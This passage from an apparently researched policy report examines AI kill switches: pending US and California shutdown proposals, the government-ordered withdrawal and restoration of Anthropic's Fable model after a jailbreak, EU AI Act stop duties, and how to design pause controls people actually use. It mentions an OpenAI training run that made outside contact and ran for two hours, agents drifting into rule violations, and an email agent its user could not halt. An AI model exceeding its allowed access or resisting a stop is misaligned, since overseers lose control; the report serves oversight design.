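The bill might not have applied to the events that prompted the debate. A jailbreak like the one Amazon reported doesn't clearly fit any of the incidents the bill covers. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

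Several proposals were pending in late 2026, but none had become law:

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require shutdown capability and let the federal government order its use | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November; Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Require a kill switch that the company controls | Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September |
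| AI Emergency Button Act (House) | Keep humans in control of complex AI systems, according to its sponsor | Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced it on 24 September |
| California's recommendations | Let state officials order an emergency shutdown | Published in November; they need legislation to take effect |

California's recommendations came from *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September. The order gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on whether the law should require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with independent organisations regularly checking that it works. The order did not itself require one. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials would use the proposed power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Legislators can introduce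 bills from 7 December.

Supporters argue that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so the government needs clear authority to shut down one that is out of control. The Fable case strengthens their argument because the government has already forced a widely used model offline, and a statute could at least set out the grounds for doing so and how to appeal. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process.

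Critics worry about the services that depend on these models. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum.

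The concern about disruption seems well founded. Lieu's draft requires the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, with no explicit duty to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would do. A hospital could lose a model and hear about it afterwards. The rules may encourage companies to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, but this helps only if the hospital has tested that replacement.

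A provider's switch also doesn't replace the deployer's own. A survey by the software company Kiteworks of 459 security and compliance professionals, cited in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

### Return to service

The restoration of Fable followed roughly the same steps as the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service, but took 19 days instead of 20 months. The MAX was grounded after two crashes that killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

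| Step | Boeing 737 MAX | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The US aviation regulator grounded the fleet in March 2019 | The government issued its order on 12 June 2026 |
| Investigation | Accident investigators and regulators examined the software and how it had won approval | Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the jailbreak report |
| Fix | Boeing changed the software and wiring, and the regulator required new pilot training | Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks the reported technique |
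| Validation | The regulator's pilots flew test flights | Government specialists tested the safeguards |
| Conditional return | Each aircraft needed the repairs, a sensor test and a flight without passengers | Selected US organisations regained Mythos first; Fable returned with the new classifier |

The aviation regulator published its conditions so every airline could see them, but Anthropic had to learn through negotiation what would satisfy the government. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, found the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials only wanted this one gap closed, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell why the government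 gave its approval.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, which is good evidence about this jailbreak but not much evidence about others. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale could guide decisions about restarting a model as well as stopping it.

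The proposed laws are weak on how a withdrawn model can be restarted. Lieu's draft has no restart procedure. A company can appeal, but an appeal mainly tests whether the order was justified. A company that accepts the order still needs a way to show it has fixed the fault. California's proposal would lift an order once the imminent danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, but the danger may have passed only because the model is off. In a survey of forty AI governance instruments, Perez found seven with binding requirements on stopping and none that fully explained when operation may resume.

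A government agency that orders a stop is a natural judge of the repair, because it knows what concern led to the order. But it may be slow to admit that the stop was unnecessary. It should therefore publish its conditions for a restart, get test results from people who work for neither the agency nor the company, and give written reasons if it refuses one. A court should be able to review that refusal.

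Even after the provider has restored the model, the deployer needs to approve it separately before using it again. Fable's new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than before, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A customer that tested Fable on 10 June was therefore using a somewhat different system in July.

At the insurer, the head of claims should decide whether to restart the model, because they answer for customers who don't get paid. Someone who didn't make the repair and has no backlog to clear should check the evidence first, and compliance staff should confirm that the approvals still apply. They should know what caused the stop and what has changed since, and see results from the cases that failed and from a large sample of ordinary ones. They should also have retested the insurer's own stop control.

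If the provider won't explain the cause, the insurer has to rely more on its own tests and restart more slowly. It could give the model 10% of claims on the first day, have staff check every result, and decide in advance how many missed urgent claims would mean returning the work to people.

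## The EU rule that high-risk AI must be able to halt safely

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, while the American kill-switch bills were still pending in late 2026. The Act requires certain AI systems to have a stop control, and it requires organisations that use those systems to suspend them when they see signs of danger. However, the EU has postponed both duties until at least December 2027, and many systems already in use may never have to comply.

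### Which systems count as high-risk

The stop requirement covers only "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring and deciding who can borrow money. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

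| Area | Probably high-risk | Probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Software that filters applications or ranks candidates | Software that finds a free time for an interview |
| Credit | Software that scores how likely a person is to repay | Software that detects financial fraud |
| Medicine | Software that looks for disease in scans and needs an outside assessment | Software that books appointments |

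A person usually makes the final decision in all three areas, but the software can still cause harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a tool that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. If the employer looks only at the applications that pass, nobody sees the candidates the tool discarded.

The refund agent and Knight Capital's router would probably not count as high-risk. Foodinho's courier management software probably would, because Annex III also covers the management of workers. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

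### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Articles | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| The provider builds in a stop, explains it and corrects faults | 13, 14 and 20 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
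| The deployer assigns people to oversee the system and suspends it if necessary | 26 | The same two dates |
| The provider reports serious incidents | 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| National authorities order corrections | 79 to 83 | 2 August 2026 |

A provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report under the last two rows until December 2027, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as the start date for reporting. The duty concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" are among those the EU postponed, as the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* confirms. Enforcement also depends on each country setting up its authority, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

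Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are also exempt from the Act until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers new copies of the same model, so a recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a stop button. Providers update most AI software often, so many may lose the exemption quickly, but some may put off a redesign to keep it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

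Providers also lack a finished European standard to follow. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still in development in December 2025, and in July 2026 Data Protection Report described the Act's standards as yet to come. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Without one, it has to work out for itself what counts as an adequate stop.

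The guidance on incident reporting was late too. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the European Commission didn't open a consultation on a draft until 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### From the stop button to the recall order

The duties start with the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the oversight rule, the people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse a single output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider can build the stop into the system or specify one for the deployer to set up. A written procedure for cutting off a recruitment tool's access to applications might therefore qualify, and it could be more dependable than a button inside the tool.

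Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. Perez notes that the only technical measures the article names are those that help people interpret the system's output, so a provider might write very little about the stop function.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the authority and either the provider or the distributor. This threshold is fairly low because deployers don't need proof of a fault.

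The Act treats a bank's duty to monitor as fulfilled if the bank follows the financial rules on internal governance. This concession mentions only monitoring, so a bank would apparently still have to suspend a credit model that it had reason to think was dangerous.

A deployer can suspend only its own use of a system, so protecting other customers depends on the provider. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers.

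The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority, or 10 days if somebody has died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for an infringement that affects people in several countries. The first report can be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. For medical devices, the provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights under this article, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

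These are deadlines for informing an authority. A deployer that waited to complete the notification before stopping a system as fast as Knight's router would stop it far too late.

If the authority finds that a system is dangerous and breaks the rules, Article 79 lets it order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system. Article 82 covers systems that follow all the rules but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers formal failings such as missing documents.

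A recall can include disabling a system that customers are already using. But Perez points out that no authority is allowed to operate the stop that Article 14 requires. He calls the whole arrangement a chain of notifications. It sets the order in which companies tell one another about a problem, but not the order in which they act, and it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

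### A recruitment tool that starts rejecting women

A hypothetical recruitment tool comes onto the market in 2028, when all these duties apply to it. It normally passes about 30% of both men and women to the next stage. After an update, an employer finds in its weekly check that the tool passed 120 of 400 men (30%) but only 18 of 300 women (6%). At the usual rate, about 90 women would have passed. The gap is much too large to be chance, although a change in who applied might explain part of it.

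The employer has reason to suspect discrimination and should suspend the tool that day (day 0), before anyone knows the cause.

It is less obvious whether this is a "serious incident". The Act's definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, but the European Commission's draft counts only breaches that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. One of the draft's examples is a recruitment tool that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, but it sets no minimum number of people affected. With 300 women affected in a week at one employer, the provider would be wise to send an initial report and complete it later.

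| Who | What they must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Suspend the tool and tell the authority and the provider or distributor | Without undue delay, so in practice on day 0 |
| Employer | If it identifies a serious incident, tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool, and tell the other employers that use it | Immediately |
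| Provider | Report the incident to the authority | Once the tool is a reasonably likely cause, and by day 15 at the latest |
| Authority | Take appropriate measures | Within seven days of the report, so by day 22 |
| Provider | Carry out any order to correct, withdraw or recall the tool | Within 15 working days at most, so by about day 43 |

If the employer can't reach the provider, it must make the report itself. The deadline could also shrink to two days if the same fault is harming applicants in at least three EU countries at once. The employer probably can't tell whether that is happening, but the provider should know where its other customers are.

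Day 43 is the outer limit, and only a provider that ignored its duty to act immediately would take that long. During such a delay, the first employer's quick suspension would not protect applicants to other employers. If those employers use the tool to screen 500 women a day, the fault would deny 120 of them a place in the next stage each day, or about 5,200 over 43 days.

Article 73 also limits how the provider can repair the tool. It forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider informs the authorities first. The European Commission's draft mentions software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. An immediate rollback could therefore destroy evidence. The provider should first disable the tool, save a copy of the faulty version and its logs, and notify the authority. It can then start the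 repair without waiting for permission, since the article only requires it to inform the authority.

The employer should also check that it hasn't become the provider. Perez explains that a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. An employer that rebranded the tool could be responsible for recalling software that another firm built and still runs.

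The women can't make anyone suspend the tool, but they can ask the employer to explain its role in their rejection and can complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account. Once the tool is off, the employer still has to reopen their applications, as in the earlier hiring example.

### What the Spanish supervisor advises

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to human oversight that gives more practical detail than the Act. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA plans to update it as the European standards develop.

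AESIA's main advice on stopping is that every high-risk system, however autonomous, should have a mechanism for immediate deactivation. The organisation should also have a business continuity plan for restoring the process the system supports. The provider's manuals should describe how to interrupt the system. For most high-risk uses, AESIA recommends that a person approve each action before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. The system should record both what it proposed and the person's final action.

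AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether staff notice. In its example, the software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot and correct it. This should happen only in a test environment, because in live use an error that nobody catches could be acted on. An employer could run a similar exercise with a batch of invented applications in which the tool rejects nearly all the women. The employer should then check whether the overseer suspends the tool as well as correcting individual rejections.

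A patient may depend on the insulin pump, so switching it off immediately could be dangerous. AESIA explains how a doctor should approve doses, but not what the pump should do after somebody stops it. The continuity plan would have to cover that.

### What the Act leaves open

Perez criticises the Act for requiring a halt in a safe state without defining that state or explaining how to reach it. He also finds no clear rule on who should stop a system or on what evidence, and no rule at all on who may restart it.

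His criticism about who should act is only partly convincing. The Act requires that the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system have authority and be able to stop it. It doesn't specify whether one person can act alone or who takes over at night.

The problem with evidence is more serious. The deployer has to judge for itself whether there is a risk, and it monitors the system using instructions that the provider wrote. If those instructions don't include comparing results for men and women, an employer could follow them and still miss the fault. Perez adds that deployers can't inspect the model, but that matters less in this example because the employer can count how many men and women pass without inspecting it.

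There is a good case for leaving the details to each organisation, because a safe state for one system could be dangerous for another. Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context, and Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff.

| System | A plausible safe state | Possible harm from a careless stop |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | No more rejections go out, and recruiters have every open application | Candidates wait longer |
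| Credit scoring | Staff assess new applications, and approved loans are still available | A buyer loses a house because the loan is late |
| Insulin pump | The patient keeps receiving a dose that a doctor has approved, or has another way to take insulin | The patient's blood sugar rises dangerously |

A single legal definition would have to be very vague to fit all three. Detailed rules on evidence could also cause harm by making staff wait for a particular statistic when the danger was already obvious.

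But the law could require organisations to answer these questions without dictating the answers. Each provider would write down what a safe state means for its system. Each deployer would name the people who can stop the system, the evidence they need to do so, and the conditions for restarting it. ISO's emergency-stop standard and the EU's trading rules already work in much the same way. This would add some paperwork, but it seems better than leaving an employer to decide all this during an incident.

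### Korea, Vietnam and NIST

Of the forty sets of AI rules that Perez surveyed, only those of the EU, Korea and Vietnam contain binding provisions for stopping an AI system in operation.

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization gives public officials a more direct power than the EU does. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. The trigger is clear, but it would not cover the recruitment tool, because discrimination in hiring doesn't threaten anyone's life or body.

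The Korean power could also be hard to use. The government can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an agency might order a stop that the company can't carry out quickly. Perez doubts that the arrangement would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no dedicated body manages it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

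Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has applied since 1 March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. When necessary, the authorities can require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment without waiting for the company to fail first.

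Vietnam is also stricter than the EU about older systems. It gives them 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and during that time the authorities can suspend any they judge could cause serious harm. A Vietnamese hospital using an older system would have until September 2027 to comply, whereas a private hospital in the EU could keep using an unchanged one indefinitely.

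In the United States, the best-known provision is voluntary. It is part of a framework for managing AI risks published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that can't penalise companies for ignoring it. Item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems to be "in place and applied", as Perez quotes it. Because of the word "applied", an organisation that has a stop procedure but never uses it would not meet the recommendation.

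## Why people do not press the button in time

A stop control can meet every legal requirement and still fail to prevent harm because nobody uses it. The emergency stop on an escalator is about as simple as such a control can be. It has a red button at the top and bottom, it works at once, and anyone may press it.

### The Davis station escalator

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. He got caught in the moving steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders pass him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. About a dozen people walked by, and roughly 18 minutes passed before somebody called emergency services, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid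 Probe* (2026). A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

Two riders tried to help, pulling at him briefly before moving on, so they had evidently seen that something was wrong. They may not have thought of stopping the machine, or may not have known they were allowed to.

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then launched a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. In late July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time somebody stopped it within about two minutes, and she escaped with a hand injury. The rider just ahead of her pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026).

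The July case shows that an ordinary rider can find and press the button quickly, but the campaign may not be why this one did, because the circumstances also differed. In July, the woman's clothing caught as she reached the bottom, with another rider right in front of her and a button close by. In February, people were passing on a parallel staircase. The different outcomes could also be due to chance. If riders press the button in time in half of all such accidents, with or without a campaign, a failure followed by a success will occur in one pair of accidents out of four.

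Bystanders also pressed the button long before the campaign. In 2011 an escalator at a Boston station malfunctioned and piled riders on top of one another, and somebody hit the emergency stop, according to NBC10 Boston. In June 2026 passers-by stopped another escalator after it trapped a person by loose clothing, and City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that firefighters and MBTA officials freed the person unhurt. The campaign may have helped in the 2026 case, or bystanders may usually press the button anyway. Four cases are too few to show how often riders press it, especially since a death attracts far more attention than an accident that a bystander cuts short.

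Even staff on duty need time to respond. When a person with a pushcart fell on an escalator at a station in Washington, D.C., the station manager took about 57 seconds to shut it down, according to *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), a report by the local rail safety regulator, WMSC. That is a reasonable response time for a fall. In a minute, the refund agent would make two payments, while Knight Capital's router made about 90,000 trades.

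### Unused stops in the record of AI incidents

Perez's incident study used the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of 1,480 reported harms and near misses. Perez developed his coding rules on 80 of the incidents. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400 from the same reports, without access to each other's answers. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

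For each incident, the models recorded what, if anything, stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. A later apology, software patch or lawsuit did not count as a stop, nor did withdrawing a system after the harm was complete.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, because the technology or the authority was missing | 632 |
| Stopped by a private organisation's decision | 76 |
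| Stopped by a regulator or government | 58 |
| Stopped by a court | 41 |
| Stopped by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Stopped by a technical control inside the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from the kind of built-in control that people usually mean by "kill switch". Another 340 stops were available but unused, so people seem to have used an available stop about four times in ten.

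That figure is weaker evidence of human hesitation than it seems. A stop counted as available if somebody could have pressed a switch or used a legal power, so the 340 cases include institutions that did nothing as well as operators who waited too long. The study also didn't record their reasons.

The number 340 is uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only 60%. Adjusted for chance agreement, the second figure is 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The hardest cases involved a company that could have switched off its own system but had no duty to do so. In 273 of the 972 incidents, one model judged that a stop was available and the other judged that it was missing. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available but unused. This worked against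 his argument that the law is what is missing, but it made the 340 larger. His other figures imply that the models agreed on that label for at most about 230 incidents.

The models may also be wrong when they agree. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly for being difficult or serious, and changed the answer in five.

The larger problem is that the database collects failures. A clerk who pauses a faulty agent before any customer notices is unlikely to make the news, so people probably use available stops more than four times in ten. The study is good evidence that many harmful systems keep running, but not of how a typical employee behaves.

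Perez found that the gap was in legal or institutional authority in 506 of the 632 cases where something was missing, which affects who should get the button. But his rules automatically put deepfakes and similar AI-generated content in that group, and Claude cited this rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 cases. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about workplaces, where missing authority usually means that nobody told the staff what they could do.

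In the OpenAI training run described earlier, a person was reviewing the alert about 18 minutes after the run's first outside contact. Staff could not decide whether to stop the run, and it continued for more than two hours.

### Pilots, plant operators and passengers

Training does not remove the problem. As an airliner nears the runway, its speed, height and direction should settle within set limits. If they don't, the approach is "unstable" and the pilots must go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away to try again. Pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 report by Blajev and Curtis for the Flight Safety Foundation, which Perez cites.

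These pilots have the controls in their hands, the authority to use them and a rule that requires them to do so. They probably continue partly because most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so they learn from experience that continuing is fine. People who supervise AI can learn the same lesson. A clerk who has let fifty odd-looking refunds through without a complaint has little reason to stop the next one. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore, which suggests that repeating the rule was not enough.

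At DuPont's La Porte plant, alarms that began at 2:51 a.m. correctly indicated high pressure but not its cause, and the operators wrongly assumed it was the one they knew best. Similarly, the 97 emails that Knight's staff received identified an error but didn't include instructions for dealing with it.

In two incidents on the London Underground, passengers used the alarm and it worked, but nobody told them that anyone had received it, and some got themselves off the train. At Holland Park station in 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm but could see no staff and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. Britain's rail accident investigators found that fear had spread because the passengers "perceived little or no response". In 2023, about 100 of an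 estimated 500 passengers left a train at Clapham Common in much the same way, and the investigators thought that a failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park might have contributed.

Research on human oversight finds that people tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and that their attention fades when a process rarely needs them. Both problems apply to someone waiting to stop a fairly reliable AI system, and improving the system may make them worse. If an agent's error rate falls from one refund in 20 to one in 2,000, a clerk checking 100 refunds a day will see an error about once a month instead of five times a day. Perez cites Green's review of 41 policies on government use of algorithms, which concluded that the policies rely on a human check that people cannot perform.

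### A button that people know they may press

Transport operators have not always wanted riders to notice the stop button. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize the stop buttons on its escalators, because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a prominent sign is a button on the screen that staff already have open, with a label such as "Pause refunds". One press should be enough. Summer Yue tried to stop her email agent by typing different instructions, which shows the risk of making a frightened person find the right words. An "Are you sure?" box is also a bad idea, because it invites users to weigh the consequences just when ISO's emergency-stop standard is meant to spare them from doing so.

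Staff who notice a fault should also have just one decision to make, which is whether to pause the agent. The partial measures described in earlier sections, such as removing one tool or returning to an older version, all require some knowledge of the fault. Knight's technicians tried to choose the right repair while the router was still trading, and they made the problem worse. A manager can choose a narrower measure once the agent is paused.

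This works only if the pause is safe in nearly all circumstances. Escalator engineers use two kinds of stop for this reason. A "glide stop" is used for ordinary halts and slows the steps gradually so that riders keep their balance, while an emergency stop is immediate and can throw them. More people can safely have access to a gentler stop, so in the refund example, the button should block new payments and keep every open case.

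Those people need to know beforehand that they are allowed to press the button. After the July accident, an MBTA spokesperson said that "any member of the public can stop an escalator", according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). The public could also have stopped the escalator in February, but nobody did. Stating this authority in a policy document will probably work no better than the sign beside the escalator. A new refund clerk should press the real button during training, to have practised before the first emergency.

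Victorian railways gave workers both the authority and the equipment to stop a train. The equipment was the detonator, a small charge clipped to the rail that exploded under a passing wheel to warn the driver. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required everyone likely to be near an obstruction, from engine drivers to gatekeepers, to carry detonators on duty. A driver who heard one had to stop and could not first judge whether the gatekeeper was right. A company can copy this by making a clerk's pause take effect immediately and letting managers review it only afterwards.

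Customers and other outsiders may need a different arrangement, because they can see the danger but not what stopping the system would do. On current British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get off safely. Similarly, a customer's report could immediately freeze that customer's refund and send an alert about the AI agent to a member of staff, who would have to respond.

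### Plain triggers and a visible response

La Porte suggests that staff should not have to diagnose a problem before they pause the agent. Under a rule such as "Pause the agent if it behaves abnormally", the clerk has to decide what is abnormal. A clerk can check "Pause the agent if refunds on any order exceed its price" in seconds, and the alert can show the order, the two amounts and the button together. Staff can look for a harmless explanation while the agent is paused.

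Gradual faults are harder to act on because no single action may look bad enough to justify a stop. Counting overrides helps, and software can do some of this. In a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), which Perez cites, a simple monitor detected about 95% of the violations that AI agents drifted into, on average three or four steps in advance. That may be enough warning if the agent waits for approval between actions, but if it acts every second, a person would have no time to respond and the monitor would have to pause it.

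Holland Park shows why the control must respond visibly to the person who uses it. The refund clerk should immediately see a message saying that the system has received the stop command and who is dealing with it. A second message should follow when payments have stopped, which may take some minutes if the command has to spread. A single combined message would mislead the clerk by reporting a stop before anyone had confirmed it. A clerk who gets no reply may improvise, perhaps by changing passwords that colleagues need to cancel the pending payments.

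### What happens if nobody answers

The 1898 rule book also required a driver who had heard a detonator to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. A breakdown in communication therefore kept the train from proceeding normally.

AI alerts can follow the same principle. If the refund agent's monitor raises an alert and nobody responds within five minutes, the software should pause the payments and keep calling people. Perez notes that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself before calling a person.

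The default pause also has to apply when someone responds to an alert but doesn't decide whether to continue. At OpenAI, a person responded within three minutes, so a rule about unanswered alerts would have changed nothing. If the run had been set to pause automatically unless the reviewer recorded a reason for continuing within ten minutes, it would have stopped about 28 minutes after the first outside contact, plus the time needed to carry out the stop. Only a recorded decision should therefore cancel the countdown, not a click on "seen".

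An automatic pause is the wrong default where pausing could injure someone. If nobody answers an alert about the insulin pump discussed earlier, the system should keep to a doctor-approved dose and call the next clinician on the list. Designers have to make this choice for each system and should record their reasons.

### Protection from blame

Fear of punishment could plausibly keep someone from pressing the button, though none of these cases shows that it did. A clerk can usually excuse hesitating by saying that the fault wasn't obvious, but pausing the refund agent by mistake causes a visible delay that is traceable to them. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system without really controlling it. An overseer who fears becoming one has good reason to avoid decisions altogether.

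The usual legal test is whether the person acted reasonably, which is fairer than asking whether they turned out to be right. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court recognised a worker's right to refuse a task that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him. London's railway byelaws forbid people to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". An employer could adopt the same standard by promising not to discipline anyone for a pause they had reasonable cause to order, even if the agent was working properly. Its incident reviews should also examine why people hesitated to press the button, because staff will learn that pressing it is the risky choice if only those who pressed it are reviewed.

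### Needless and malicious stops

Making the button easy to use will produce more false alarms. One British train operator, Greater Anglia, recorded 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or roughly 19 minutes each. Railways have long used penalties to discourage misuse. In 1933 the alarm handle carried a warning of a £5 fine.

Whether a company can accept needless pauses depends on their cost. Suppose a mistaken pause of the refund agent costs $60 in staff time. In the earlier example, the faulty agent lost $20 a minute, so pausing it 30 minutes sooner saves $600, enough to cover ten mistaken pauses. By the threshold formula used for the sepsis alerts, a clerk should press the button if the chance of a real fault is above about 9%. Most people would probably wait until they were much surer, so staff need to know the threshold in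 advance.

Misuse is also easier to trace in an office than in a station, where it may be impossible to find out who in a crowd pressed a button. A company's system can record each user, which deters pranks without making the button harder to press. If one person orders many unfounded pauses, a manager can talk to them and, if necessary, withdraw their access without changing the rules for everyone else.

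A serious attacker may prefer to disable the stop control. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It could reprogram the controllers designed to bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A company should therefore protect the settings of its stop control at least as carefully as the button. For example, raising the refund limit or removing someone from the alert list should trigger an alert.

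### When a second approver is worth the delay

Some organisations require two people to agree before anyone stops an important system. This prevents some mistakes, but the fault continues while the first person looks for the second.

Suppose finding and consulting an approver takes 10 minutes, and each minute of delay to a justified pause costs $20. Out of 100 requests to pause the refund agent, 80 are justified and 20 are mistaken, and the approver catches 15 of the mistakes. The delay costs 80 × 10 × $20 = $16,000, while preventing 15 needless pauses at $60 each saves only $900. One person should therefore be able to pause the agent alone.

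A second approver is worthwhile, however, if the order would close the retailer's whole website at a cost of $50,000. Catching 15 mistakes would then save $750,000, while the delay would cost $16,000. On these assumptions, the savings exceed the cost of the delay once a mistaken stop costs more than about $1,070.

The speed of the fault matters as much as the cost of stopping the system. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute consultation would have cost $100 million. At the hospital in Michigan, the alerts had changed over weeks, so it lost little by letting a committee discuss them.

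The company can often avoid the dilemma by splitting the order in two. One person pauses the agent immediately, and a second must approve anything broader or harder to reverse, such as closing the website, deleting data or restarting the agent. The agent stays paused while they discuss what to do next. If the approver can't be reached within a few minutes, the request should go to a named deputy so that a manager's absence doesn't block it.

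### Unannounced drills

Most organisations in the Kiteworks survey mentioned earlier had no tested way to stop a running AI agent, so they may first find out how long a stop takes during a real incident.

A drill should test the people as well as the switch. For the refund agent, testers could add invented orders to the queue, with refunds that exceed the purchase price and go to an account the retailer controls. They would tell one senior manager and nobody else, since people who expect a test watch more closely than usual. Someone then records when the first bad refund went out, when a member of staff noticed, when that person decided to act, and when the last payment left. The results might look like this:

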